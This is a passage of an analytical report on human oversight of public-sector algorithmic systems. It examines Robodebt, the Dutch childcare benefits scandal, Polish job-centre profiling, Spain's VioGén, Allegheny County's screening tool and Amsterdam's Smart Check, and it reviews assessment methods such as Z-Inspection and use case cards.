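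The Royal Commission delivered its report in July 2023. In the preface, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes says she was startled by the "myriad of other ways in which it failed the public interest". The report called for automation with "human agency at its centre", plain-language explanations for the people affected, and published business rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine. Publishing the formula would have let outsiders predict false debts for people with irregular earnings without seeing any files.

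### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: a human check that did not help

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, used a model to score benefit applications for the risk of errors or fraud, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International examined the model in 2021 and found that these officials received no information about why an application had scored highly. Non-Dutch nationality could raise the score. The officials could act on a case but lacked what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, so they were poorly placed to notice when nationality had raised a score.

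The model was only one part of the scandal. The authority also investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agencies, and it applied the repayment rules so strictly that parents who could not account for a small part of their own contribution could lose the entire year's benefit. A parent who had received €12,000 and could not prove a payment of €200 might have to repay all €12,000. An official who checked that file carefully and applied the rule correctly would still have caused the family serious financial harm.

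Tens of thousands of parents suffered, many of them from migrant backgrounds. It is hard to say how much of the damage the model caused, because the same family could also face a group investigation and the repayment rule. But the case shows that a manual review between a risk score and a decision does not guarantee that the decision is safe.

The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of some 230 families in 2017. Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws pursued the story, and so did a few members of parliament. The country's highest administrative court kept accepting the severe repayment rule until October 2019, so parents who appealed got little help from judges. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed the government, parliament and the administrative courts.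 The government resigned the following month.

### Poland: almost every profile accepted

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. It used 24 items of information, eight from registration and the rest from an interview in which a counsellor matched the person's answers to a fixed list. Each answer earned up to eight points, and being a woman earned one. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* that more than 22 points put a person in the second profile and more than 59 in the third.

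People in the second profile could apply for most of the available help, including training and subsidised jobs. People in the third could get hardly any, and this limit may have affected 300,000 to 400,000 people a year. They still kept free health insurance without having to look for work, an arrangement some may have preferred.

Job centre counsellors had to enter a reason to change a profile but not to accept one. *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) reports from ministry documents that counsellors accepted 99.4% of profiles in the first six months. More than half of the counsellors never changed a profile, and in almost a third of the job centres nobody did. Changes later became more common but stayed below 4%.

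The labour ministry treated the small number of corrections by counsellors as evidence that the tool worked. This reasoning was circular because it assumed that the counsellors, who were there to catch the tool's mistakes, were catching them. The ministry's own documents acknowledged that staff avoided making corrections, and it later added a list of standard reasons to make correcting easier.

There were good reasons to doubt the tool. Its designers used a method from psychological testing, in which a hidden quality such as mathematical ability explains how people answer a set of questions. They applied it to a supposed "distance from the labour market", measured partly by age, education and place of residence. But that distance does not explain how old people are or where they live, as the method would require. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues also found that the designers never properly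 tested whether the scores measured employability. The ministry had set the scoring to place about 60% of people in the second profile and 20% in each of the others. A counsellor could move one person to another profile but had no say over those proportions.

In 2019, the researchers asked one counsellor in each of 190 job centres what they did when a profile seemed wrong.

| Response to a profile that seemed wrong | Share of counsellors |
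|---|---|
| Always corrected it | 18% |
| Usually corrected it | 40% |
| Corrected it about half the time | 9% |
| Usually left it | 24% |
| Never corrected it | 9% |

A third of the counsellors thus usually or always left results unchanged when they believed them to be wrong. This is direct evidence of deference, unlike the acceptance rate alone. The other answers are harder to reconcile with so few recorded corrections. Perhaps counsellors rarely thought a profile was wrong, or overstated how often they acted.

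AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas, attributes the low rate mostly to a lack of time, and also to fear of trouble with supervisors if somebody later questioned the decision. Practice varied between offices. Some staff treated the computer as the decision-maker and others as one part of a wider assessment, according to HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018). A newer study of the Polish tool, *How Context Matters* (2025), focuses on reviewers' surroundings rather than their mental habits, and identifies four influences on oversight: the policy itself, the organisation, the professionalism of the staff and the technology. Teaching counsellors about automation bias would change little if their managers still expected an explanation for every correction.

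### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Poland's ministry read its override rate as praise for the tool, and critics read the same figure as a failure of oversight. Both readings are possible because the rate combines three quantities:

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Here *e* is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers change, and *f* is the share of correct outputs they change by mistake. The overall override rate is not very informative on its own. As an example, three imaginary offices each have 1,000 outputs and an override rate of 1%. For simplicity, every change to a wrong output makes it right.

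| Office | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 200 | 10 | 0 | 190 |
| C | 200 | 0 | 10 | 210 |

Office A has a good system and excellent reviewers. Office B's reviewers miss 95% of the errors, and Office C's reviewers make the results worse. A high rejection rate would be no easier to interpret, because reviewers can reject advice often without making better decisions, as happened in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

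An assessor can tell the offices apart only by knowing which outputs were wrong, and that requires information about what happened afterwards or an independent check of the cases. For Polish profiling, the relevant outcome was whether people in the third profile would have found work with more help. The job centres could hardly find out, because those people received so little of it.

Override records can also miss some of what reviewers do. Polish counsellors sometimes entered answers chosen to produce a particular profile. The program then produced that profile and the records counted it as accepted, so an audit of only the final decisions would wrongly suggest that the counsellors had deferred to the program.

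### VioGén: acceptance rates and killings

Spain's VioGén system has a similar rate of acceptance and much graver outcomes. Police use it when a woman reports violence by a current or former partner. An officer fills in a form, the software estimates the risk of further violence, and that risk level determines which protective measures the police must take. Between July 2007 and January 2025, the system covered more than 831,500 women and over 7.1 million assessments, according to the Spanish Interior Ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025).

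Officers using Viogén keep its automatic risk score about 95% of the time, according to an external audit by Eticas, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. Officials gave the same figure to the New York Times, whose investigation The Star reprinted as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). In the version police used until 2024, officers could raise the risk level but not lower it, according to a research poster by Martinez, Garcia and colleagues. An officer who disbelieved a woman therefore could not remove the protection the software had recommended. But nobody could correct a score that was too high, even when officers were urgently needed elsewhere.

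Under this rule, a 5% override rate across all 7.1 million assessments would mean that officers raised the level about 356,000 times. Some of those decisions may have saved lives, but the rate cannot show how many, or how often officers should have raised the level and did not.

The outcome data are troubling but incomplete. The Star reports that current or former partners had killed at least 247 women after a VioGén assessment. The New York Times found, in a judicial review of 98 of these killings, that the system had rated 55 of the women as negligible or low risk. About 8% of all women rated as negligible risk and 14% of those rated as low risk reported further harm.

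The 55 cases show that a woman can be killed after receiving a low score, but they can't be used to measure how well the system ranks risk. Suppose police assess 100,000 women. They place 90,000 at the lower levels, where 2 in 10,000 are later killed, and 10,000 at the higher levels, where 10 in 10,000 are. Eighteen women would be killed at the lower levels and 10 at the higher ones. Almost two thirds of the victims would have had low scores, even though women with high scores were five times as likely to be killed. To judge the ranking, an evaluator needs to know how many women were assessed at each level as well as how many were killed.

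Police protection also makes it harder to compare risk scores with outcomes. If police guard a woman VioGén rated as high risk and nobody attacks her, the score may have been too high or the protection may have worked. Evaluators therefore need data on both the outcomes and what the police did in response to each score.

Outsiders have had limited means to evaluate the Spanish government's tool for predicting domestic violence. Published evaluations have been fairly positive, but critics object that the evaluators work on the tool with the government, as The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) reports. From 2018, Eticas repeatedly offered the ministry a free, confidential audit. The ministry did not accept, and Eticas relied on interviews and public information instead. Only 35% of the women it interviewed knew their risk score, so most could not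 have told an officer that it seemed too low.

A score can also influence a decision it wasn't designed for. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes a mother who asked a judge to stop her children's father from seeing them. The judge refused, partly because police had estimated a low risk. Seven months later, in September 2018, the father killed both children. Because the judge had relied partly on the police estimate, the two human checks were not independent. The same article calls VioGén's performance reasonable and says nobody thinks things would be better without it.

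VioGén remains in use in a revised form. VioGén-2 started in October 2024 according to *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy, 2025), but in January 2025 according to Martinez and colleagues. A new police protocol took effect in mid-2025, and *Datos Estadísticos Sistema VioGén a 31 10 2025* (Ministry of the Interior, 2025) has a category for cases assessed under it. The revision abolishes the lowest risk level, "not appreciated", according to El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género*.

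The protocol also requires police to identify cases that could turn lethal or that endanger children, and to alert judges and prosecutors. A central office supervises the system and collects reports on killings. Spain's Ministry of the Interior has therefore assigned someone to look across cases, as a human on the loop should. To learn whether this works, the public would need regular figures on repeat violence at each risk level and on how often officers changed the score.

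### Allegheny County: overseers who caught errors

The most encouraging evidence comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send the case for investigation. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20, using public records to predict whether a child will enter care or be the subject of another report. If the score for entering care is 18 or higher, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

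For a time, a fault made some database queries feeding the tool return zero instead of real data, such as a record of earlier contact with child welfare, so workers saw some scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and what they had done. Their data covered 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017, including a period before the tool was in use.

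The workers used the tool. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after its introduction, but they chose different ones. Among cases whose correctly calculated score was high enough to require a supervisor's approval, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

They also overrode the screen more often when it was wrong. They investigated 66% of the cases it marked as needing approval to dismiss, but only 57% of those the fault had marked by mistake. They dismissed about 43% of these false alarms, even though each dismissal required a supervisor's agreement. The check was still far from complete, since they investigated most of the false alarms.

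The workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15 but the true score was higher, they investigated nearly 60% of cases, compared with around 30% of other cases with the same displayed scores. The displayed score made almost no difference to how often they investigated cases that belonged in the group needing approval, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

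De-Arteaga and colleagues also found that, after investigating cases with an understated score between 11 and 15, social workers offered services to more than half of the families, compared with 15% for other investigated cases in that range. The call workers' extra investigations therefore seem to have found families who needed help. But nobody investigated the cases that call workers had screened out, so the study could not count all the children the workers missed.

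In this study, a "wrong" score is one that differs from the score the model should have produced. A correctly calculated score can still be a bad prediction, and the study does not establish how well workers noticed bad predictions. Some scores differed because the facts changed, for example when investigators identified a different adult as the suspected abuser. Still, staff partly compensated for a fault in the tool, a success for human oversight that short experiments with unfamiliar tasks had given little reason to expect.

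The conditions in Allegheny help explain this. Workers heard the call and could open the original records, so they had information that the faulty queries had missed. They had also made these decisions before the tool existed. The tool displayed a score without an explanation, which may have encouraged them to read the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest these reasons based on their analysis and conversations with county staff, but did not test them separately. It is unclear whether workers hired after the tool was introduced would do as well, since they would never have practised without it.

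The study found no sign that the tool made racial disparities in investigations much better or worse. When reviewing individual cases, the workers compensated for many wrong scores but do not seem to have recognised the common fault behind them. Finding it required comparing the tool's inputs with the correct records across many cases.

### Who noticed the harm

The people who reviewed individual cases did not end any of the three abandoned or discredited practices. Objections came from several places, and it usually took a long time for anyone with enough authority to act.

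| System | Who raised the problem | What changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Government officials before launch; later recipients, tribunals, lawyers and the press | A court challenge, followed by a royal commission |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Parents, the ombudsman, journalists and members of parliament | New case law and a parliamentary inquiry |
| Polish profiling | Campaigners, the data protection authority, state auditors and the human rights commissioner | A constitutional ruling, after which the government withdrew the tool |
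| VioGén | Victims' families, outside auditors and the press | A revision by the ministry, which cites its accumulated experience |
| Allegheny screening | Call workers in individual cases; the county disclosed the fault itself | A repair to the database queries |

Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that the tool was ineffective and could discriminate, with single mothers, disabled people and rural residents more likely to be placed in the third profile. But the tool was ended on different grounds, after the constitutional court ruled in 2018 that parliament, rather than the government, should have specified which personal data it could use. If parliament had done so, the same scoring might have continued.

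The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, had to go to court before it could publish the scoring rules. Researchers could then examine the formula and find faults that no counsellor would have seen from one interview. This supports Smuha's argument that people should have a right to information without first having to prove that a system harmed them.

Staff sometimes spoke up about problems with these systems. An official evaluation found that 44% of Polish job centres considered profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted to change it. Australian officials had raised the legal problem with Robodebt before it began. In both countries, people inside the administration knew of the problem years before the practice ended, but they could not stop the system or did not insist. An assessor should therefore ask what happens after a reviewer objects.

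### How far the cases generalise

These systems are a poor sample of public automation. Inquiries investigate failures, so Robodebt and the Dutch scandal can show how oversight fails but not how often. A benefits office where caseworkers correct a mediocre tool will rarely be the subject of an inquiry. Allegheny is unusual in a different way, because the county was open enough to disclose a fault and let researchers study it.

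Comparison groups are also scarce. There was no matching group of Australians whose debts an officer checked, and no Polish region where counsellors worked without the profiles. The Allegheny study compares periods before and after the tool's introduction. This is a weaker design than random assignment of cases, which the child protection experiment in *Better Together?* used.

Most of the systems were technically simple. Robodebt averaged income using arithmetic, the Polish profiling system added up points, and VioGén used classical statistics until at least 2024. Some might not count as AI under the AI Act, but they raised the same oversight problems. Their simplicity made some faults easier to find, since anyone with the Polish scoring sheet could work out a person's profile by hand. An office that uses a language model to assess claims would have no such sheet, and the model's fluent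 explanations could persuade reviewers in a way that Allegheny's bare scores did not.

Agencies could produce better evidence without waiting for a scandal. Showing police or child protection workers false scores in live cases would be unethical, but an agency could have a second official judge a random sample of cases without seeing the score, compare the two decisions, and follow what happened to the people concerned. Unlike an override rate, this would show whether seeing the score improved the first official's decisions.

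## What reported assessments found

An assessment can change a decision only while an organisation is still willing to alter or drop the system. Researchers, officials and journalists have described several assessments in enough detail to judge whether they changed a decision. Two examined medical tools, and the most thorough examined welfare software in Amsterdam. The city abandoned that software, but not because the staff who reviewed its output had caught a problem.

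### How Z-Inspection works

Z-Inspection is a method for assessing an AI system against the expert group's 2019 guidelines. Its developers considered the guidelines too general for any particular setting and the checklist too static for systems that change over time. They therefore replaced the checklist's fixed questions with a structured discussion among specialists. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) describes the method's three phases.

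In the *set-up* phase, the organisers check for conflicts of interest, assemble a team and agree on the limits of the assessment. For a medical system, the team might include doctors, engineers, lawyers, philosophers, social scientists and patient representatives.

The *assess* phase has four tasks, which the team can repeat:

1. Write scenarios that describe who uses the system, what they expect from it and what happens at each step.
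2. List possible ethical, technical and legal issues in the specialists' own words.
3. Map each issue to the guidelines' four principles and seven requirements.
4. Check claims about the system against the evidence.

In the *resolve* phase, the team recommends how to deal with the issues. It may also monitor the system afterwards, because a system that was trustworthy at launch may not stay that way.

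If a team used this method on the benefits screener, a social worker might write that people are afraid to apply, and an engineer might write that caseworkers approve flags in batches. The team would then map the first issue to societal well-being and the second to human oversight. Because the specialists start with their own words, they can raise problems that the seven headings would not have suggested. They then have to agree on what each problem is to map it to a heading. But none of the four tasks requires them to ask whether better oversight would reduce the fear of applying. When requirements conflict, the team describes the tension and recommends a response, which the organisation can reject.

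### Emergency calls in Copenhagen

Zicari and colleagues applied the method to software that helps emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen recognise cardiac arrest. Dispatchers had been missing about a quarter of cardiac arrests outside hospital, and a patient's chance of survival falls by roughly 10% for every minute without resuscitation. Since autumn 2020, the software has transcribed every emergency call and alerted the dispatcher if it detects signs of an arrest. The dispatcher can act on the alert or ignore it.

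This is a clear example of a human in the loop. The dispatchers have medical training, helped design the alert and attended a session on how to respond to it. The software does not explain its alerts, but dispatchers can ask the caller again whether the patient is conscious and breathing.

The software recognised cardiac arrests faster than the dispatchers but raised more false alarms. On recordings of 108,607 calls from 2014, it took a median of 44 seconds to recognise an arrest, compared with 54 for the dispatchers. Only 20.9% of its alarms were correct, compared with 33.0% of theirs. For every 100 arrests correctly identified, the software raised about 378 false alarms and the dispatchers about 203.

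Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues then ran a randomised trial in which dispatchers saw the alerts on some calls but not on others (*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, 2021). According to Zicari and colleagues, the trial covered 5,242 calls. The software detected more arrests than dispatchers did alone, but dispatchers who saw its alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than those who didn't. Dispatchers may have had good reason to doubt the alerts, since about four in five were false. Each dispatcher also handles only 10 to 20 cardiac arrests a year, so they get little practice in telling true alerts from false ones.

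Letting dispatchers overrule the software has both benefits and harms for patients. If dispatchers obeyed every alert, they would recognise more cardiac arrests, but they would also send ambulances to people who did not need them while other patients waited. If they ignored alerts freely, they would protect those other patients but lose much of the software's benefit. The project's leaders set the software to miss few arrests because they thought a missed arrest much worse than a false alarm. They still limited false alarms because these could waste resources and harm other patients. A dispatcher handling one call can't tell whether the leaders struck the right balance; that takes someone with figures for the whole service, including how long other patients waited.

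Human review was more clearly useful for calls in languages other than Danish. The developers had trained the software only on Danish, but many dispatchers also understood English or German, so they could correctly handle individual calls that the software had misunderstood.

The assessment came too late to affect the decision to introduce the software, which was already in use when the trial results appeared in January 2021. Zicari and colleagues call their work a self-assessment because the project's leader took part and co-wrote the paper. They excluded the company that built the software to avoid a conflict of interest, and they could not examine its proprietary model. However, they obtained anonymised data from the trial and reproduced its findings, which is a stronger check than relying on the project's own account.

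### A diabetes tool before clinical use

Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-design for Trustworthy AI*, used Z-Inspection earlier in a system's life. Researchers at Seoul National University had built a tool to explain *polygenic risk scores*, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants on a person's chance of developing a disease. The tool covers type 2 diabetes and displays the genes that contribute most to the score. Three groups, one each for ethics and law, medicine, and technology, first worked separately to avoid influencing one another. The assessors also piloted HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method.

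The medical group worried that doctors would rely too heavily on the score and treat it as a diagnosis. It also noted that the developers had used data from Korean and Japanese populations, so the score might mislead people of other ancestry, including groups that genetic medicine already serves poorly. The two problems are connected because doctors can allow for this weakness only if they know which patients it affects. A warning on the screen could prevent a doctor from misinforming a patient, but the inequality would remain because patients outside those populations would still have no reliable score.

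The technical group concluded that the tool was not yet ready for clinical use. The medical group said that doctors needed to know who should use the score, when, and for which decisions. The developers received these findings while they could still redesign the tool, and the discussions strengthened the case for making good explanations a main design goal. But this is weak evidence that an assessment can stop a system, because nobody had to give up a tool already in use. The assessors were also not fully independent, since the developers attended several of the medical group's meetings and some assessors worked at the same graduate school.

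### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to decide which welfare applications needed further investigation. Caseworkers had been making that decision, and more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find a larger share of incorrect applications, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

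#### The safeguards

The city chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace to individual factors. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Officials consulted the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, all of whom approved.

The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, on a Dutch government website, lists three human checks. One employee would confirm that a flagged application deserved investigation, a second would investigate it, and a third would make the final decision. Staff would receive training and written instructions to counter automation bias. The city also completed a data protection assessment and the Dutch Human Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (IAMA).

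On paper, this oversight is stronger than most of the laws and schemes described earlier require. But the investigation itself causes part of the harm, because investigators can ask for bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. The third employee could still approve the payment, but could not undo an unnecessary home visit.

#### The bias tests

Before the pilot, Amsterdam ran the model on recent applications and had experts investigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares four ways of measuring whether the original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally.

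| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among people who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three measures, but a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. The results differ by measure partly because about 60% of non-Dutch applications warranted investigation, compared with about 47% of Dutch ones. These figures come from dividing the third row by the fourth, which gives the share that did not warrant it. When groups differ like this, an imperfect model cannot perform equally for both on every measure. The city chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

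By that standard, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as people with Western ones. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations seldom do before introducing such a system. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

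To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had warranted investigation, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. It did the reverse for the remaining cases. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared. However, men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged, and the gap between parents and other applicants grew.

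#### The residents' objection

In late 2021, officials presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included welfare recipients and their advocates. In March 2022, the council advised the city to stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data to find them was disproportionate. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, members also objected to using age as a risk factor and to the lack of transparency and democratic control.

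The city accepted the council's criticism of the design and removed age and other variables, but it rejected the criticism of the use and continued with the project. The project manager told the journalists that the council's members had been too emotional about the benefits system to ever support the plan. Elected city councillors learned about the pilot only in the month the city had planned to start it.

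Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, made a similar objection. He warned that correcting for nationality would not guarantee fair treatment of, for example, women with a migration background. He also questioned whether a city should judge people by predictions based on the past behaviour of others, even if the mistakes were spread evenly. He suggested that the city look instead for people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

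#### The pilot and the decision to stop

The pilot ran for several months in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. Lighthouse Reports found that Smart Check led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted one. The bias had also changed direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

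One likely reason for the extra flags is that the city had trained the model on past investigations. More than half of those cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such cases will predict too many problems among ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports thinks that the city could have corrected this by raising the score needed for a flag, but that the new bias would have been harder to explain or remove.

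Openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account, in which the model appeared to outperform the old method, false alarms fell and the bias analysis was inconclusive. Chance could explain part of the disagreement about bias. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men. A 22% higher rate for women would mean about 98 wrongly flagged. If the model treated both sexes alike, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about one time in six. With more wrongful flags, the same percentage gap would be stronger evidence of bias.

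Chance cannot explain why the accounts differ on accuracy. The journalists' account is better supported because the city gave them pilot figures broken down by group. But the model replaced the caseworkers' first screening during the pilot, so there were no caseworker decisions on the same applications to compare with the model's.

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

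A finding of collective harm, or at least a failure to rule it out, therefore changed a decision. People working on the loop compared groups, and a person in command acted on the results. The three employees assigned to each flagged file had no comparable role. The outcome supports Smuha's case for looking beyond individual decisions, but it comes from only one project, in a country where an earlier benefits scandal had brought down a government.

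Some people who worked on Smart Check thought the city gave up too soon. The project manager wanted another 12 months of tests, and a former data scientist on the team pointed out that the city had gone back to caseworkers whose decisions it had also found to be biased. The city later postponed a promised report on that bias several times. The data scientist's point is a fair criticism of what the city did next, but not a strong reason to have kept the software, because a city that knows its caseworkers wrongly flag too many women can work on that problem directly.

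### Whether assessors agree

Of those who assessed Smart Check, the data protection officials and Deloitte approved it, while the Participation Council and de Zwart opposed it. They were answering different questions more than disputing the same facts. An assessor can approve how a system handles personal data without having a view on whether a city should score its poorest residents.

Assessors may also disagree because they have different ideas of what a system is for. *Use case cards* (Hupont, Fernández-Llorca and colleagues, 2024) presents a standard form designed to reduce this problem. The form records the intended purpose, the users and other people affected, the inputs and outputs, and foreseeable misuse. It also records the type of product, whether the system is a safety component and where people will use it, all of which help determine its risk level under the AI Act. A diagram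 shows how people interact with the system.

One example is a camera that takes a picture when everybody smiles. It seems harmless, but one workplace reportedly used similar technology to let staff open the door or print documents only if they smiled. Two assessors who knew only that the software detected smiles could easily put it at different risk levels. In another example, software detects possible cheating in exams and alerts an instructor, who decides what to do. The card lists this use as high-risk despite the instructor's review, consistent with the rule that a human check does not change the risk level.

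Six people, including two legal policy experts from the European Commission, developed the cards in a two-day workshop. Eleven others with experience in AI policy then read three completed cards and answered a questionnaire. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the cards an average of 4.09 for ease of understanding and 3.82 for providing the information needed to assess the risk level. Five of the 11 thought an important field was missing.

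These scores measure whether experts found the cards useful, not whether the cards help them agree. Hupont and colleagues did not have the experts classify the same systems independently and then compare their answers. They also worked from drafts of the AI Act rather than the final text.

A test of agreement would have to allow for chance. Suppose two assessors sort 100 systems, and each puts 20 in the high-risk class. If they chose at random, they would still agree on about 68 of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). A common measure, Cohen's kappa, counts only the agreement beyond that:

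kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the assessors agreed on 80 systems, an agreement rate of 80%, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. This is little more than a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The same test could compare an expert with a language model, or assessors with and without the cards.

The cards also have a field for the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which range from ending poverty to protecting the climate. It is the field closest to societal well-being, but the designers added it partly to track beneficial uses. A provider could record that a benefits screener helps reduce poverty without mentioning that it discourages eligible people from applying. One of the three respondents who wanted to remove something from the cards had concerns about this field.

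### What assessors can verify

In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) proposed 66 checks to assess whether a system meets each requirement. They grouped the checks under the seven requirements from the 2019 guidelines and four more headings for the Act's rules on management, risk and records. They distinguished *controls*, which examine procedures and safeguards, from *tests*, which measure how a system behaves.

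| Requirement | Controls | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Manual override, human supervision, organisational oversight, informed consent, user preferences, opting in or out, audit trails | None |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Design that respects fundamental rights, an independent ethics committee or officer | Energy use and carbon footprint |

The list has seven checks for oversight but only three for well-being. None of those three measures effects on public debate, trust in institutions or people's willingness to claim benefits. A benefits agency could record its electricity use, refer to fundamental rights in its design documents and appoint an ethics officer without finding out that eligible people had stopped applying. The fairness checks include group comparisons like Amsterdam's, so the list covers some collective harm, but it covers almost no harm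 to society as a whole.

Although the list for oversight is longer, an assessor using it would confirm that caseworkers can override the software but would not measure how often they correct its mistakes. The experiment with planted files described earlier would measure this, but none of the seven checks resembles it.

The imbalance partly reflects the AI Act. Buscemi and colleagues expect others to extend their list, but an assessor who used it unchanged could easily give well-being little or no attention, as happened in their own example.

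That example is software that detects cyberattacks on the internal networks of vehicles made by Scania, a Swedish manufacturer. The published results cover six of the seven oversight checks and have entries under every heading except societal and environmental well-being. Such software probably has few effects on democracy or social relations, so a short entry would have been reasonable, but the energy test would still have applied. The oversight entries mix existing arrangements with recommendations. For instance, engineers could override the software's decisions during development, but giving vehicle owners control over its alerts was only a suggestion.

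### Publication and follow-up

Smart Check's failure is well known largely because Amsterdam tested the system and disclosed the results. Lighthouse Reports had investigated similar systems elsewhere and sometimes fought for more than a year to obtain documents. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias. Published assessments are therefore a poor guide to how common such problems are, because an organisation that looks for problems and publishes them can appear worse than one that does neither.

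The public record can also be out of date. The Algorithm Register marks Smart Check as no longer in use, but the entry still describes the model as fairer and more accurate than the city's staff, as officials believed before the pilot. It does not mention the pilot's results, although its last edit was in September 2025, almost two years after the city stopped the project. It gives a web address for the data protection assessment but none for the human rights assessment (IAMA), so residents cannot learn from the register whether IAMA had identified the eventual problem.

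Long-term evidence is scarce even for the more developed methods. Brodersen, Caggiano and colleagues (2025), writing on behalf of the initiative behind Z-Inspection, argue in *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* that such assessments make systems more reliable and increase trust, but they acknowledge limited evidence on long-term performance and public trust in clinical use. They also warn that assessments can turn into box-ticking, that human control may exist only formally, and that a team without patients or marginalised groups may reflect only the views of institutional experts. In Amsterdam, the city consulted the people affected but overruled them.

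Outside checks can make an organisation's own reports more credible, but data protection law often prevents it from releasing individual records. Amsterdam and the journalists partly solved this problem. The journalists designed the tests, and the city ran them on its own computers and gave the journalists only totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports considers this a possible model for examining other public systems. The arrangement still required trust in the city, which could not fully reproduce its own earlier results when it reran parts of the analysis.
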